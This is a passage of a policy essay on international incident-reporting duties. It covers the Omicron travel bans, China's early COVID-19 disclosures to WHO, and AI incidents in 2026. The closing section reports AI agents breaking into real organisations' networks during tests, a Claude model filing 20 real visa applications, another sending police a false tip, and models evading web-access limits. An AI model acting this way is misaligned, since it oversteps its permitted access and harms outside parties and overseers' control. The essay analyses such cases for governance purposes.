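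South Africa's experience in 2021 is the clearest example of other countries punishing a prompt report. The first known case of the Omicron variant of COVID-19 dates from 9 November. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana shared the virus's genetic sequence with colleagues abroad, and South Africa told WHO about the variant on 24 November. Britain was the first to ban flights from the region, and the United States announced entry restrictions on 26 November. *Omicron*, a medical article on the episode, notes that the variant was already dominant in Britain when the country lifted its ban on 15 December. The bans had delayed the variant's spread there by a few weeks at most.

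The travel bans seriously harmed southern Africa's tourism, although estimates of the total loss are hard to separate from the effects of the pandemic itself. *The End of the Beginning* adds that patients in the region were often among the last to get vaccines adapted to Omicron. South Africa bore the full harm of reporting and received little help in return. Critics warned at the time that other governments would conclude that reporting was not worth it.

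### Whether the 2005 rules made reporting faster

Individual cases can support almost any view of the rules, so researchers have also measured delays across many outbreaks. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) examined 347 outbreaks that WHO had listed in its public bulletin. For each one, it estimated when the first patient fell ill or sought care, when the outbreak was discovered and when the public first heard of it. The median delay was 20 days to discovery and 32 days to the first public report.

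People discovered outbreaks faster after the International Health Regulations took effect in June 2007. On any given day, an undiscovered outbreak was about 84% more likely to be discovered than before. Public reporting sped up much less, and chance could explain that improvement. This is discouraging because a duty to notify should mainly shorten the wait between discovery and disclosure, while better laboratories and internet searches also help people discover outbreaks.

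Kluberg and colleagues then repeated the comparison with other dividing dates. The improvement in discovery was largest when they split the outbreaks at June 2005, two years before the rules took effect. Some governments may have started to prepare when they adopted the rules in May 2005. But the SARS epidemic and the growth of the internet could have produced the same pattern without any new rules.

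The longest delays did become rarer. The average number of outbreaks that took more than 117 days to become public fell from 2.4 a year before June 2007 to 0.75 a year afterwards. In the least democratic quarter of countries, the median delay was 10 days to discovery but about 32 to a public report, compared with 17 and 23 days in the most democratic quarter. This is only suggestive of concealment, because Kluberg and colleagues saw no clear trend across all four groups and the countries had different diseases.

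These figures can't settle whether the duty works. Outbreaks that governments successfully hid never entered WHO's bulletin, so the sample leaves out the worst violations. A government might also have told WHO in confidence weeks before the first public report, which could come from a journalist.

Outbreaks became public about 10 days sooner on average when non-government sources reported them first, according to *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications*, though the difference was not statistically significant. Governments shortened their own delays by about 6% a year between 1996 and 2009. *Bringing together emerging and endemic zoonoses surveillance* notes that by 2012 most of WHO's recent outbreak investigations had started with unofficial reports, but warns that false rumours can bring unjustified sanctions on poor countries that cannot quickly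 disprove them.

### Empty duties or conspicuous silence

One reading of this record is that a duty to notify has no effect without penalties. On this reading, governments report incidents they could not have hidden, as Japan did, or incidents whose consequences they are willing to accept, and they find a reason to exempt the rest. Russia, the likely source of the ruthenium, refused access to the site and suffered no obvious consequence. The countries that banned flights from southern Africa suffered none either. Mexico would have answered WHO's question in 2009 without any treaty, on this reading, because it wanted foreign laboratories to look at its samples.

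The other reading is that these duties work mainly by making a government's silence easier to notice. According to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*, WHO's access to unofficial sources has given states less reason to hide outbreaks than they had under the old health rules. A duty gives outsiders a standard question to ask and makes a refusal to answer look bad. Mexico made its first report one day after such a question. Even in the Nyonoksa case, Russia felt obliged to give the IAEA a legal excuse, which other governments could then examine.

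The ruthenium case is a problem for this second view, because Russia stayed silent even though its silence was very conspicuous. Exposure works only if others respond by withdrawing trade, trust or help. A large nuclear power that is already on poor terms with its accusers has much less to lose than a country that needs foreign laboratories and tourists.

If reporting duties have no effect without penalties, governments under an AI treaty would report little beyond incidents that a victim had already made public. They would justify not reporting others by saying that a system was military or that a breach had no significance abroad, much as Russia did. Negotiators would have to add very large penalties, because AI incidents may be easy to hide. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such penalties.

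If governments give notice mainly because they expect to be exposed, whether they do so would depend on where an incident leaves traces. When AI agents break into foreign networks, a false denial could be exposed as soon as an employee talked or an investigator matched the records, so notices about such attacks should come within days. On both readings, governments would mostly keep quiet about a loss of control that stayed within a company's own network.

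The evidence fits the second reading better for countries that depend on others, and the first for great powers guarding a weapons programme or their prestige. This is a problem for AI because the most serious incidents will probably start in the United States or China, which could do without foreign help more easily than Mexico could. But their AI companies have customers all over the world who can leave if they learn that a government covered up an accident, so both governments have more to lose than Russia had at Mayak.

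Rewards look more promising than penalties, for the same reason as in the calculation. African governments reported more meningitis when reporting brought them vaccine. An AI agreement would need similar rewards, such as help during an attack and limits on retaliatory bans. After what happened to South Africa, governments would want to see those limits respected at least once before relying on them.

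## What China reported in the first weeks of COVID-19

China had more reason than most countries to report a new lung disease promptly. Its slow disclosure of SARS in 2003 had damaged its reputation, and it had since built an online system that let hospitals report unexplained pneumonia directly to Beijing. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the Health Regulations had bound China for twelve years.

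WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December, within about a day of Wuhan's first notices to hospitals, but not through a notice from the Chinese government. For the next three weeks, it didn't have enough information to judge how dangerous the virus was. The case against China is mainly about those three weeks.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) gives the fullest public chronology. WHO's members requested the review, and Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, led it. *China Confronts COVID-19* (Kang, 2021), a set of Associated Press investigations, adds evidence from leaked Chinese documents and recordings of WHO's internal meetings.

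| Date | Wuhan and other Chinese cities | National government | WHO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–27 December | Doctors send a sample to a private laboratory; a hospital reports unexplained pneumonia to a district health office | No known report | Knows nothing |
| 30 December | The city health commission sends two urgent notices to hospitals | Learns of the outbreak at about this time | Knows nothing |
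| 31 December | The city publishes a bulletin on 27 cases | Sends experts to Wuhan | Learns of the outbreak from public sources |
| 1–3 January | A Wuhan laboratory sequences nearly the whole virus | Briefs WHO on 3 January | Asks for information, then for verification; hears of 44 cases |
| 5–11 January | A Shanghai laboratory publishes the genome on the 11th | Registers no new cases from the 5th | Alerts all governments on the 5th |
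| 12–15 January | Doctors in Shenzhen find a family cluster | Warns provincial officials privately on the 14th | Learns of a case in Thailand on the 13th |
| 20 January | Wuhan receives its first WHO mission | Confirms publicly that the virus spreads between people | Starts a two-day visit to Wuhan |
| 23 January | Wuhan locks down | Supports the lockdown | Its Emergency Committee is divided |
| 30 January | The lockdown continues | Has reported 170 deaths | Declares an international emergency |

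### What doctors and officials in Wuhan knew

On 24 December, doctors sent a sample for testing from a pneumonia patient who was not responding to the usual treatments. Two days later, a hospital treated a woman who had been to the Huanan Seafood Market. Her husband and son had not been there, but their chest scans soon showed similar patterns. The Independent Panel thinks the evidence of spread between people was not definitive in December, but that by the end of the month there were signs that such spread was likely.

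Genetic sequencing also pointed to a new coronavirus resembling SARS, and the doctors told the local health authorities. SARS is on the always-notify list. The virus turned out to be a relative of SARS, so the list did not strictly apply. But officials who heard "SARS-like" had an obvious reason to call Beijing and WHO.

The Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent its two urgent notices to hospitals on 30 December. Officials closed and cleaned the market over the next two days. On 2 January, national television reported that police had punished eight doctors for "rumor-mongering". The police also reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned former classmates in a private chat. Li died of COVID-19 in February, and the police withdrew the reprimand after a national investigation found it improper. Dali Yang, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, told the Associated Press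 that the affair was "truly intimidation of an entire profession".

Officials then made cases hard to count. They added a patient to the official total only after a positive test and after a laboratory in Beijing had sequenced the sample. Hospital staff had to send information up through their supervisors, which defeated the purpose of the online system. Investigators looked for people with severe pneumonia who had visited the market, so they missed mild cases and people who had caught the virus from a relative.

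According to internal bulletins that Kang cites, China's national disease control centre registered no new cases from 5 to 17 January. By then, hundreds of patients were appearing at hospitals in Wuhan and across the country. Wuhan's province, Hubei, held its two main political meetings of the year during this period, and bad news would have been unwelcome. But Kang could not establish whether local officials failed to report the cases or national officials failed to record them.

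One episode suggests that Beijing was partly at fault. On 12 January a team led by the Hong Kong microbiologist Yuen Kwok-yung confirmed the virus in six members of a family in Shenzhen, hundreds of miles from Wuhan. Yuen later said he had informed disease control offices at every level, including Beijing. The national figures did not include the family, and Shenzhen did not record its first confirmed case until 19 January.

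### What Beijing knew

The national government knew about the outbreak by 31 December, when it sent a team of experts. On 3 January the National Health Commission ordered laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. So the government already considered the matter sensitive, though it may not yet have known how serious the outbreak was.

The experts reassured their superiors. Xu Jianguo, who led the first team, told a Hong Kong newspaper on 6 January that there was "no evidence of human-to-human transmission". A second team, led by Wang Guangfa, went to Wuhan on 8 January and also found no clear signs of it, although more than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill while the team was there. Wang caught the virus himself and later wrote that he had always suspected it could spread between people.

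Beijing began to take the outbreak more seriously when Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January, in a woman who had flown in from Wuhan. The next day Ma Xiaowei, the head of the National Health Commission, held a confidential teleconference with provincial health officials. According to a memo that Kang obtained, Ma called the outbreak the "most severe challenge since SARS in 2003". The memo said that clustered cases suggested possible spread between people, and it instructed all regions to prepare for a pandemic. On 15 January the disease control centre began its highest-level emergency response, and the commission sent the provinces 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed".

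That same day Li Qun, who headed the centre's emergency office, told state television that the risk of sustained spread between people was low. President Xi Jinping first commented publicly on 20 January, six days after the teleconference. That evening Zhong Nanshan, a leading epidemiologist, confirmed on television that the virus was passing from person to person. Between the teleconference and Xi's statement, Wuhan held a banquet for tens of thousands of people, and millions of travellers passed through the city for the Lunar New Year. Kang estimates that more than 3,000 people caught the virus in that time.

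The memo came from an anonymous source, but it is fairly strong evidence because two other people familiar with the teleconference confirmed its contents, and the government published a shortened version in February. The commission itself said it had called the teleconference because of the Thai case and the coming holiday travel.

Some specialists defend the six-day wait. Ray Yip, who used to run the US disease control agency's office in China, thought the government was acting sensibly in private and called the wait "not an unreasonable delay". Benjamin Cowling, an epidemiologist at the University of Hong Kong, noted that health officials who raise an alarm too early lose credibility. These are reasonable points about warning the Chinese public, but they do much less to explain why Beijing would not tell WHO, which can receive information in confidence.

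### What WHO was told

WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December 2019. That morning, a Chinese business site reported on one of Wuhan's notices, and Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask about the outbreak. ProMED, a website that carries outbreak reports, posted a machine translation of the business site's article, which WHO's scanning system picked up. In the afternoon, Wuhan published its own bulletin, and WHO's office in China noticed it and informed the regional office.

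WHO's regional office formally asked China for more information on 1 January and sent a verification request on 3 January. China's National Health Commission briefed WHO staff that day and emailed details of 44 cases. WHO announced the outbreak on Twitter on 4 January and alerted every government on 5 January.

After this quick start, China released information slowly. Three government laboratories had sequenced the virus by 3 January but did not publish the genome then, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHO Officials Faced 'Considerable Frustration' With China's Delays*, which draws on the Associated Press investigation. The genome became public on 11 January, when a Shanghai laboratory released it on a virologists' website. The laboratory had submitted it to an international database six days earlier. The government laboratories published their sequences after the Shanghai release. Without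 the genome, laboratories abroad could not easily design a test for the virus or work out how it was related to other viruses.

In the recordings, WHO officials complain about this in the week of 6 January. Maria Van Kerkhove, an American epidemiologist at WHO, said, "We're going on very minimal information." In another meeting, Gauden Galea, who ran WHO's office in China, said the Chinese government was passing on news 15 minutes before state television broadcast it. After the genome came out, China took at least two more weeks to provide detailed patient data. According to the Associated Press, the recordings came from a longtime source who was at first too frightened to let reporters use them. They show what WHO staff thought they lacked, but they are not a full record of what China sent.

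WHO was much more positive in public. It thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" and praised its transparency. The recordings suggest that WHO officials hoped praise would get them more data. They also worried about losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble.

The lack of data affected what WHO told other countries. On 14 January, the day of the teleconference in Beijing, WHO posted on Twitter that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence of spread between people, though a WHO scientist told reporters that limited spread was possible. According to the Independent Panel's companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), WHO kept warning of the possibility but did not say until 19 January that there was evidence of limited spread.

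### Whether China met its duties

Under the article on notices, the 24 hours for reporting an event begin only after the government has assessed it. An annex on the required capacities of national health systems says officials should assess urgent events within 48 hours, and the Independent Panel describes this as part of the procedure. If the two limits are added together, a notice was due within 72 hours of the authorities learning of the event, and the deadline depends on whose knowledge starts that period.

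| Starting point | Notice due by | China's first information to WHO, on 3 January, was |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December: a hospital tells a district health office | 30 December | Four days late |
| 30 December: the city health commission alerts hospitals | 2 January | One day late |
| 31 December: the national government sends experts | 3 January | On time |
| 14 January: the head of the health commission gives a private assessment | 15 January, with only the 24 hours left to run | Twelve days early |

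The last reading is hard to defend, because it would reward a government for delaying its judgement. A new pneumonia with no known cause was unusual, and it was serious enough to put patients in hospital, so officials could have answered yes to two of the decision chart's questions by 31 December. But it would be hard to prove when they answered them.

China apparently never sent WHO an unprompted notice. WHO heard about the outbreak through three routes, all of them public or foreign, and the briefing of 3 January followed two requests from WHO. A city bulletin posted online does not replace a message from the national contact point. Still, this failure caused very little delay, because WHO's office read the bulletin shortly after the city posted it.

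Whether China replied to WHO on time also depends on which request began the 24-hour response period. China answered the request of 1 January after two days and the formal verification request of 3 January on the same day. China could argue that the period began only with the formal request, and it would probably be right.

The information China sent later was much less satisfactory. Follow-up reports must be timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed, and include laboratory results where possible. China could have sent the genome, which government laboratories held for more than a week. Beijing could say that it reported no new cases between 5 and 17 January because none had been registered. That would explain the case count, but not why it didn't report the judgement that Ma gave provincial officials on the 14th.

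A government that never notified WHO could argue, on a technicality, that it had no duty to keep WHO informed, because that duty follows a notification. This result would be perverse, and the article on verification requests closes most of the gap by requiring governments to supply the same kinds of information when WHO questions them.

China rejects accusations that it lacked transparency. A foreign ministry spokesman called them "unfair" in 2020 when asked about the Associated Press findings. China's white paper of that year, *Fighting COVID-19: China in Action*, as summarised in *The impact of Public Health Emergency (PHE) on the news dissemination strength*, begins with the hospital's report of 27 December. It then cites the city's bulletin of 31 December, which advised people to wear masks and avoid crowded spaces, and says that the National Health Commission shared the genome with WHO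 by 12 January. A second white paper, in April 2025, again defended the government's openness and argued that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States.

Much of the first white paper's timeline is correct, and the response it describes compares well with the response to SARS. Chinese scientists isolated the virus by 7 January and had a test by 10 January. Doctors in Wuhan did well to spot a new disease among ordinary winter pneumonia cases within a few weeks. But the date the white paper gives for the genome is a day after the Shanghai laboratory made it public.

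China's best legal defense is that the text required little. The Panel's companion report found that some of the information-sharing requirements "are too vague", and Kang concluded that China gave WHO "the minimal information required by law". If that is right, China met its obligations, but they were inadequate. But the words "timely" and "sufficiently detailed" must rule out some conduct, and withholding a finished genome for over a week during an outbreak is about as clear an example as there could be. On balance, China probably breached the duty to keep WHO informed, while a breach of the duty to give first notice is much harder to establish. Villarreal notes that the duty to report diseases had never received so much attention, and that lawyers debated whether the general law on states' wrongful acts applied.

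### Two official diagnoses

The Independent Panel mostly blamed the system. It said it did not intend to assign blame for the early weeks, but its January 2021 interim report found that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures "more forcefully" (quoted in The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*). Its final report concluded that the Health Regulations "constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". WHO has to verify reports step by step and keep them confidential, while a respiratory virus and rumours about it spread within hours.

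The Panel also criticised how WHO handled uncertainty. WHO described the risk according to the evidence it had, so it reported no clear proof of spread between people. The Panel thought WHO could have told governments to assume such spread until someone showed otherwise, as a precaution with any new respiratory germ. China's silence would then have done less harm, because governments would not have had to wait for China to confirm such spread. This approach would also have produced false alarms, which the Panel evidently considered acceptable.

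A WHO committee of 20 outside experts reviewed the regulations themselves. Its May 2021 report concluded instead that the rules were broadly sound but that governments and WHO had applied them badly. It found fault with early alerts and notices, compliance, and funding and political support for the system. Villarreal adds that the committee wanted a closer look at the role of contact points.

An analysis in *The Lancet* that November compared governments' actions with their obligations. As Tandon reported in India's *Tribune*, it found that notices under the regulations, confirmation that the virus spread between people, the emergency declaration and, most importantly, many governments' response could all have come faster.

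If the rules were at fault, states should rewrite them, and the Panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to visit the sites at short notice. If the rules were adequate but governments failed to follow them, rewriting them would achieve little. The evidence from Wuhan partly supports both explanations. Better rules could have set a deadline for the first notice, but the existing rules already called for sharing the genome.

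### What an earlier warning would have changed

A formal notice on 30 December would by itself have given WHO one extra day. WHO lacked the content of later messages, especially the genome and the evidence of spread between people.

Kang cites a paper which found that a public warning a week earlier, with social distancing, masks and travel restrictions, could have cut cases by up to two-thirds. This matches a model by researchers at the University of Southampton that used data on people's movements to simulate what would have happened in mainland China if the country had isolated patients, restricted travel and reduced contact between people sooner. The results are close to what simple arithmetic gives if infections double every four and a half days.

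| Measures start earlier by | Fewer cases, according to the model | Fewer cases, if infections double every 4.5 days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 66% | 66% |
| Two weeks | 86% | 88% |
| Three weeks | 95% | 96% |

By the same calculation, the six days between the teleconference and Xi's statement would account for about 60% of the cases in that first wave. But these figures estimate the effect of acting earlier, which is different from reporting earlier. They assume that China would have imposed the same measures when it had confirmed only a few dozen cases, and that people would have complied as well, though closing a city of 11 million is easier to justify after its hospitals fill up. The model also covers only China, so it cannot show whether the virus would have spread abroad anyway, though fewer infected travellers would have given other countries more time.

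China's delay in sharing the genome may have delayed its own response by several days, because a case in Thailand persuaded Beijing to act, and an earlier test could have confirmed that case sooner. WHO published its first test protocol on 13 January, two days after the Shanghai laboratory released the sequence. If a government laboratory had published the sequence on 3 January, laboratories abroad might have had a test by about the 5th. The infected woman travelled to Thailand on the 8th, and with a test available, doctors there could have confirmed her case within a day or two instead of on the 13th.

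Other governments also made little use of the warning they did receive. WHO's Emergency Committee was divided when it met on 22 and 23 January, although the Independent Panel thinks the outbreak probably already met the criteria for an international emergency. The committee recommended declaring one on 30 January, when there were 98 known cases in 18 countries outside China. It believed that countries could still interrupt the spread if they found and isolated patients quickly, but most governments did little until March, when their hospitals began to fill.

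The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". It said that governments did not appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and that waiting seemed less costly than acting before they were certain. The form of the warning also contributed to the delay. Chatham House's *Coronavirus* (2020) observes that very few members of the public know what a WHO emergency declaration means. On 11 March, WHO started calling COVID-19 a pandemic. Many governments took that more seriously than the declaration, although the word "pandemic" had no legal force under the regulations of the time.

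In the United States, President Trump dismissed the disease for weeks while the government sent out faulty test kits. In May 2020, researchers at Columbia University published a modelled estimate that starting the same social distancing one week earlier in March would have prevented about 36,000 American deaths by 3 May. Like the Chinese estimates, this assumes that people would have complied equally well before they saw the danger. By March, a lack of notice from China could no longer explain the delay.

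Some governments responded much better to the same information. By 1 January, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which had both experienced SARS, had announced that they would screen travellers, based on a news report and a city bulletin. New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam also moved early to contain the virus, and the Panel found that countries that acted as a precaution fared much better than those that waited to see. Early notice is therefore most useful to governments that have already decided how to respond to uncertain reports.

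### Where the system failed

Wuhan's mayor at the time, Zhou Xianwang, said that as a local official he could disclose information only after being authorised. Beijing depended on local officials who might lose their jobs over bad news. Everyone could therefore plausibly blame someone else, and a treaty that binds only the national government does not change what a hospital director in Wuhan has to fear. It would help to let doctors report directly to the national office and to protect them when they do. China had built a direct reporting system after SARS, but local officials could still override it because the doctors who used it were not protected.

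The same problem would arise with AI incidents, because the first person to see something wrong is usually an engineer whose manager has reasons to wait. A duty to notify would need to apply once people well below the minister know of an incident, including people in private companies. Otherwise, a government could comply by not asking them.

The deadline in the Health Regulations made this worse, because it starts only after a country has assessed the event, so a country can gain time by assessing slowly. A deadline that ran from the first credible report to any public authority would at least start on a date that outsiders could check, such as 30 December, when the city issued its notices. But countries would also report more events that turn out to be harmless.

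WHO's dependence on China is harder to fix. WHO needed Chinese permission to visit Wuhan, and Chinese scientists held nearly all the data. WHO could share information without China's consent only if China refused to cooperate, and China never quite refused. It held briefings, sent partial lists of cases and agreed on 15 January to a visit, which took place five days later. A government can thus avoid most of the pressure the rules allow by regularly supplying a little information. WHO could have said publicly in the second week of January that it lacked the data to rule out spread between people. That would have been accurate and would have warned other governments without accusing China.

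WHO was still asking China for data five years later. In June 2025 its scientific advisory group on the origins of new diseases, a panel of 27 experts, published WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025). The group found that the weight of the available evidence suggested the virus had passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not conclude "exactly when, where and how" this happened (quoted in Global News). WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information on work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. According to WHO (2025), China had provided none of this, so all the hypotheses, including a laboratory leak, remained open.

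China's National Health Commission refused to endorse part of the WHO panel's report. It said the panel had found no new evidence and blamed "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025). China's failure to share the records does not show that it is hiding a laboratory accident, because a government may also withhold records to avoid embarrassment over its markets or its early response. The records might have ruled out a laboratory accident, but WHO has no power to demand them.

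## Who would know of an AI incident, and what could be kept secret

Other countries can detect radiation and disease that cross their borders, but an AI incident may leave no record except in a company's logs. The incidents that became public in 2026 give a rough indication of how often this happens.

### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When outsiders heard |
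|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July | The victim, within days | 16 July; OpenAI named itself on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 2026 | OpenAI | A month after OpenAI discovered it |
| Anthropic's Claude models break into three organisations | April to July | Anthropic, in a review of old tests | 30 July |
| A Claude model breaks into a fourth | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
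| A Claude model takes unauthorised actions in a British government test | By early August | The UK's AI Security Institute | 4 August |
| Google's Gemini hacks three companies | 2026 | Unclear | Nearly two months later |
| A Claude model sends police a false tip | July | Anthropic, in late September | Early October |
| A Claude model files 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October |

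In five of these eight cases, the company behind the model noticed first. The victim raised the alarm in one case and a government tester in another. Google's case is harder to classify because Gemini hacked the three companies during an outside lab's test run. Fischer and Presta recount that Google told the public only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The table can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed, so the share that only companies know about is probably higher than it suggests.

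Even the companies often did not know about incidents at first. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs because OpenAI had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, and it found three break-ins by its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mix-up with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet.

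That review missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, the nonprofit that was to investigate from outside. The batch contained the January break-in, SecurityWeek reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives the scale of the search, or about 120 million transcripts for each break-in. Anthropic was trying to find its own incidents and still needed two attempts, the second of which succeeded partly because it was preparing for an outside investigation.

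The British case comes closest to a monitoring station. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the AI Security Institute was running Claude Mythos 5 itself and had deliberately given it internet access. The institute could therefore see what the model did without relying on the developer to disclose it. But such a lab sees only its own tests, and few countries have one. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Elmgren and Koh want the center to provide the technical help for a US–China channel.

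### Anthropic's October disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes four groups of cases. Claude models had run commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on their web access. Anthropic judged that the harm was minimal and that these cases were much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

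Two of the incidents became widely known. In one, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it instead (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The model filed one visa application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems. In the other incident, a model told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about a homicide. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

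The State Department had the first visa application for more than four months before Anthropic found it, and the police had the tip for about two. No public account suggests that either had recognised the sender as an AI model. Radioactive fallout has a physical signature, which helped laboratories trace the ruthenium detected in 2017 to the southern Urals, but a form that a model has filled in badly looks much like one from a careless person. So although these incidents left traces outside Anthropic, only Anthropic could tell what they were.

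The delays also show the limits of a duty to notify. Anthropic took roughly two months to discover the false tip and then no more than about two weeks to tell the police. A strict deadline for notification would have shortened only the second period. The police complained about the whole delay, which was reasonable because a false lead harms a murder investigation from the day it arrives.

Anthropic named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It said that some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies, and that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. The State Department and the Philadelphia police then identified themselves. This was fair to the victims, but a foreign government reading the report could not have known from it whether any of its own websites were among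 the rest.

### From a company to a foreign government

If the model had sent its 20 applications to Canada's immigration department, Anthropic would have had to decide whether to tell Canada, the US government or both. Any American officials it told would then have had to decide whether to pass the report on.

**The United States.** Fischer and Presta note that no federal law clearly requires a company to report such an event. The White House has demanded reports anyway, through the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump created in the autumn. In a statement on 9 October, the task force said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The statement names no penalty. It refers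 to an agreement that AI companies signed with the White House in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

The procedure is still being planned. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a system that gives the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model into ignoring its rules). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or regulations at its first meeting.

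The day after that meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's safeguards, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. They also cover near misses and set up channels for reporting both to the agencies. Companies that followed the practices would report the events that outsiders are least able to see, but no company has to follow them.

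Congress could make reporting compulsory. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blames the summer's failures on faulty test environments that established security standards could have prevented, and thinks an incident-reporting law is plausible. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

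The task force's statement does not address foreign governments. It calls for transparency towards "the entities involved and the public" and cooperation with federal and state police. Canada's immigration department would count as an entity involved on an ordinary reading, but Anthropic would then be the one to notify it. American officials are free to warn allies, and American cybersecurity agencies often do. California's law lets state officials forward incident reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but it lists no foreign recipients.

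The choice of officials may make it harder to share reports with other countries. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force, and the Pentagon is designing the reporting system. People in these jobs classify a great deal of what they receive. An ordinary engineering record could become secret once it reached Washington, and an official would then need permission to send it abroad.

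In the **European Union**, makers of the most powerful models report serious incidents to the AI Office. Makers of high-risk systems report to a national authority, which must inform the European Commission at once. The AI Act's confidentiality article allows, but does not require, the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with whom they have a confidentiality arrangement. In the Canadian example, the AI Office could have warned Ottawa if such an arrangement existed, but the visa applications would probably not have met the Act's definition of a serious incident, so the office might never have received a report.

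One advantage of the EU route is that an American company can report to a foreign authority without its own government's approval. OpenAI did this when it told the AI Office, which represents 27 countries, about the Hugging Face incident in the United States. Because OpenAI wants to sell its products in Europe, the EU had more influence over what the company disclosed than any diplomatic request would have had.

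China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents took effect in November 2025. Companies that run networks in China must report serious incidents to the authorities, in most cases within hours, and regional officials must quickly forward the most serious ones to the national internet regulator. The rules are stricter than any in the United States. But they only cover damage to networks, data and services that harms China's state, society or economy. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a Canadian ministry, the company could argue that it didn't have to report the incident because the harm occurred outside China.

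These rules require information to be reported to Beijing but create no duty to pass it on. Regulations from 2021 also forbid anyone to give foreign organisations details of an undisclosed flaw in a network product, unless the recipient makes the product. If a Chinese developer's AI agents escaped through such a flaw, as OpenAI's did, the developer could not lawfully explain the flaw to a foreign victim until it was public, and only the government could decide to share it.

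| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where a company's report goes | The White House task force; state offices | The AI Office or a national authority | Internet regulators, police and the authority for its sector |
| Is the report compulsory? | Under state laws with narrow triggers; the White House demand has no stated penalty | Yes, for serious incidents | Yes, for serious network incidents |
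| May the authority tell a foreign government? | Yes, at its discretion | Yes, under a confidentiality arrangement | Yes, if the government decides to |
| Must it? | No | No | No |

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, compared 24 countries and suggests that this gap is common. It had contributors from Chinese companies and European universities. Around two-thirds of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for monitoring risks. Only about a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30%, or at most seven countries, had them for notifying other countries, sharing cases and holding joint exercises.

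The study judges readiness from publicly verifiable arrangements, as they stood on 31 August 2026. A published record of how officials handled actual reports would be stronger evidence, because a country can have a sound procedure that nobody has used for anything serious. California will provide a little of this stronger evidence from 2027, when its emergency office must begin publishing a yearly summary of the incident reports it receives, with the companies' identities removed.

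### What the older agreements left out

Governments have never agreed to tell each other everything. All three older agreements leave room for secrets, but they do it in different ways.

| Agreement | What it left out or protected | What states still had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | The movements of submerged submarines | Signal when submarines are exercising near other ships |
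| Early Notification Convention | Accidents with nuclear weapons, which states may report if they wish | Report accidents at any reactor, including a warship's |
| Health Regulations | Patients' personal data; most notices stay confidential at first | Report the outbreak itself |

The naval exclusion was necessary for an agreement because neither navy would have signed a text that exposed its submarines. The signal for exercises preserved some of the safety benefit by warning other ships to take care without revealing the submarine's location.

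The convention does not require countries to report nuclear weapons accidents, but the five countries that then had declared nuclear arsenals each said that they intended to report them too. After the Nyonoksa explosion, Russia still claimed that the convention did not apply. Such promises are easy to make and seem to have little effect when a government wants to keep a weapon secret.

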